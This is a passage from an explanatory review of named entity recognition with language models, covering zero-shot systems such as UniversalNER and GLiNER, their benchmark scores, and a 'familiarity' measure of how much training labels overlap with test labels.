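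There are other possible explanations. LLaMA mistakenly marked more ordinary text as names, so it may just have been more likely to predict a name. "Marcello" is also a recognisable first name, and the sentence contains a clue.

In the Sanskrit study, the fine-tuned language models had no such advantage. With the broad entity types, missed names made up 71% of Qwen's errors and 74% of Gemma's, about the same as MuRIL's 75%. This would make sense if LLaMA's advantage in English came from many of the names appearing in its pretraining data, though the two studies also differ in models, languages and test design.

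### Tests on new entity types

A language model may also have to label entities of a type missing from its NER training data. Researchers usually test this zero-shot, meaning that the system has not trained on the target dataset. Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for many later ones.

For *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took about 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for pretraining, and asked ChatGPT to list every entity and choose a type for each. Filtering left 240,725 entities with 13,020 types, and they fine-tuned LLaMA models on this data to answer one question per type. They also included questions about types absent from the passage, where the right answer is an empty list. Without these questions, average F1 on seven held-out datasets fell from 53.4 to 31.5, presumably because the model had never learned to return an empty list.

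Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, trained a much smaller model on the same data. Its input is a list of type names followed by the sentence. The model computes a vector q for each type name and a vector S for each span of up to 12 words, then scores every pair:

probability that the span has the type = σ(S · q)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system considers only pairs that score above 0.5. The user can add a new type by adding its name to the list, without a new output layer.

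| System (2023) | Average F1, seven held-out datasets | CoNLL-2003, zero-shot | CoNLL-2003, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.5 | 52.5 | – |
| UniversalNER 7B | 53.4 | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| GLiNER, large | 60.9 | 64.6 | 92.6 |

The zero-shot test on CoNLL-2003 mostly involves familiar types, since person, organisation and location were the three most frequent types in the ChatGPT-labelled data. The 20 to 30 points that fine-tuning adds therefore can't come mainly from learning what a person or a place is, and more likely come from learning the dataset's conventions. In a restaurant query cited by Zhou and colleagues, their model marked "asian cuisine" where the annotators had marked only "asian". Annotators also disagree about types; for example, ACE marks some pronouns as facilities and OntoNotes doesn't. When the team put the dataset's name in the prompt during fine-tuning, F1 on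 facilities rose by 22 points.

More recent zero-shot scores are similar. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) reports 61.6 to 66.5 on CoNLL-2003 for newer versions of GLiNER, and *GLiNER-BioMed* (2025) reports 59.8 across eight biomedical datasets with 58 types. In *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026), Golde, Haller and Akbik came within 1.4 points of the general-purpose Qwen3 32B with a model about 90 times smaller. They explain that training sets with thousands of overlapping and synonymous labels force a model to learn what label descriptions mean, so it can apply descriptions not seen in training.

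### Overlap between training and test labels

Such large training sets also make it less likely that an entity type in a test set is new to the model. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, trained GLiNER on five of them and tested it on seven common benchmarks. In some cases, more than 80% of the test types occurred in the training set. F1 was generally higher for those types than for the rest, and it rose by roughly 4 to 8 points for every tenfold increase in the number of training mentions. This gap between seen and unseen types is equivalent to the one between seen and unseen names.

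An exact comparison of labels would miss near-synonyms such as "corporation" and "organization". The team therefore measured overlap by meaning:

1. Use a language model to turn every label into a vector, and calculate the similarity between the test type and each training type, with negative values set to 0.
2. Repeat each similarity once for every training mention of that type.
3. Sort the list and keep the K highest values, s₁ to s_K. The study uses K = 1,000.
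4. Take a weighted average in which the kth value has weight 1/k:

familiarity = (s₁/1 + s₂/2 + … + s_K/K) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Suppose the test type is "musician". The training data has one mention of the type "singer" (similarity 0.8) and many of the type "person" (similarity 0.5). With K = 3, the familiarity is (0.8 + 0.25 + 0.167) / 1.833 = 0.66. If there were at least three "singer" mentions, it would be 0.8.

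Averaged over the test types, the results were:

| Training set | Familiarity | Zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| PileNER (used for UniversalNER and GLiNER) | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 |

Familiarity and F1 rise together, but the training sets also differ in other ways. For instance, PileNER averages 20.5 mentions per passage and LitSet only 0.8, because LitSet leaves many names unmarked. Within each training set, a type's familiarity correlated moderately with its F1, from 0.30 to 0.52.

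A second experiment gives better evidence, because it varied the types within a single training set. The team kept only the training types close to the test types, only distant ones, or only a group in between. With NuNER, F1 was 45.8 for close types, 33.6 for the group in between and 28.0 for distant ones. (The paper attributes this 17.8-point drop to PileNER, but its table gives it for NuNER.) With PileNER, the corresponding scores were 45.8, 30.8 and 33.3. Close types clearly helped in both sets, but the measure didn't reliably predict which of the other two groups would be harder to learn from.

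Familiarity measures only the labels in the NER training data. Golde and colleagues point out that a model may already have learned in pretraining that Google is a technology company. Google may then be easy to label even if "technology company" is a new type. A start-up founded last month would be much harder to label with the same type, and an average F1 over the whole dataset doesn't separate the two cases.
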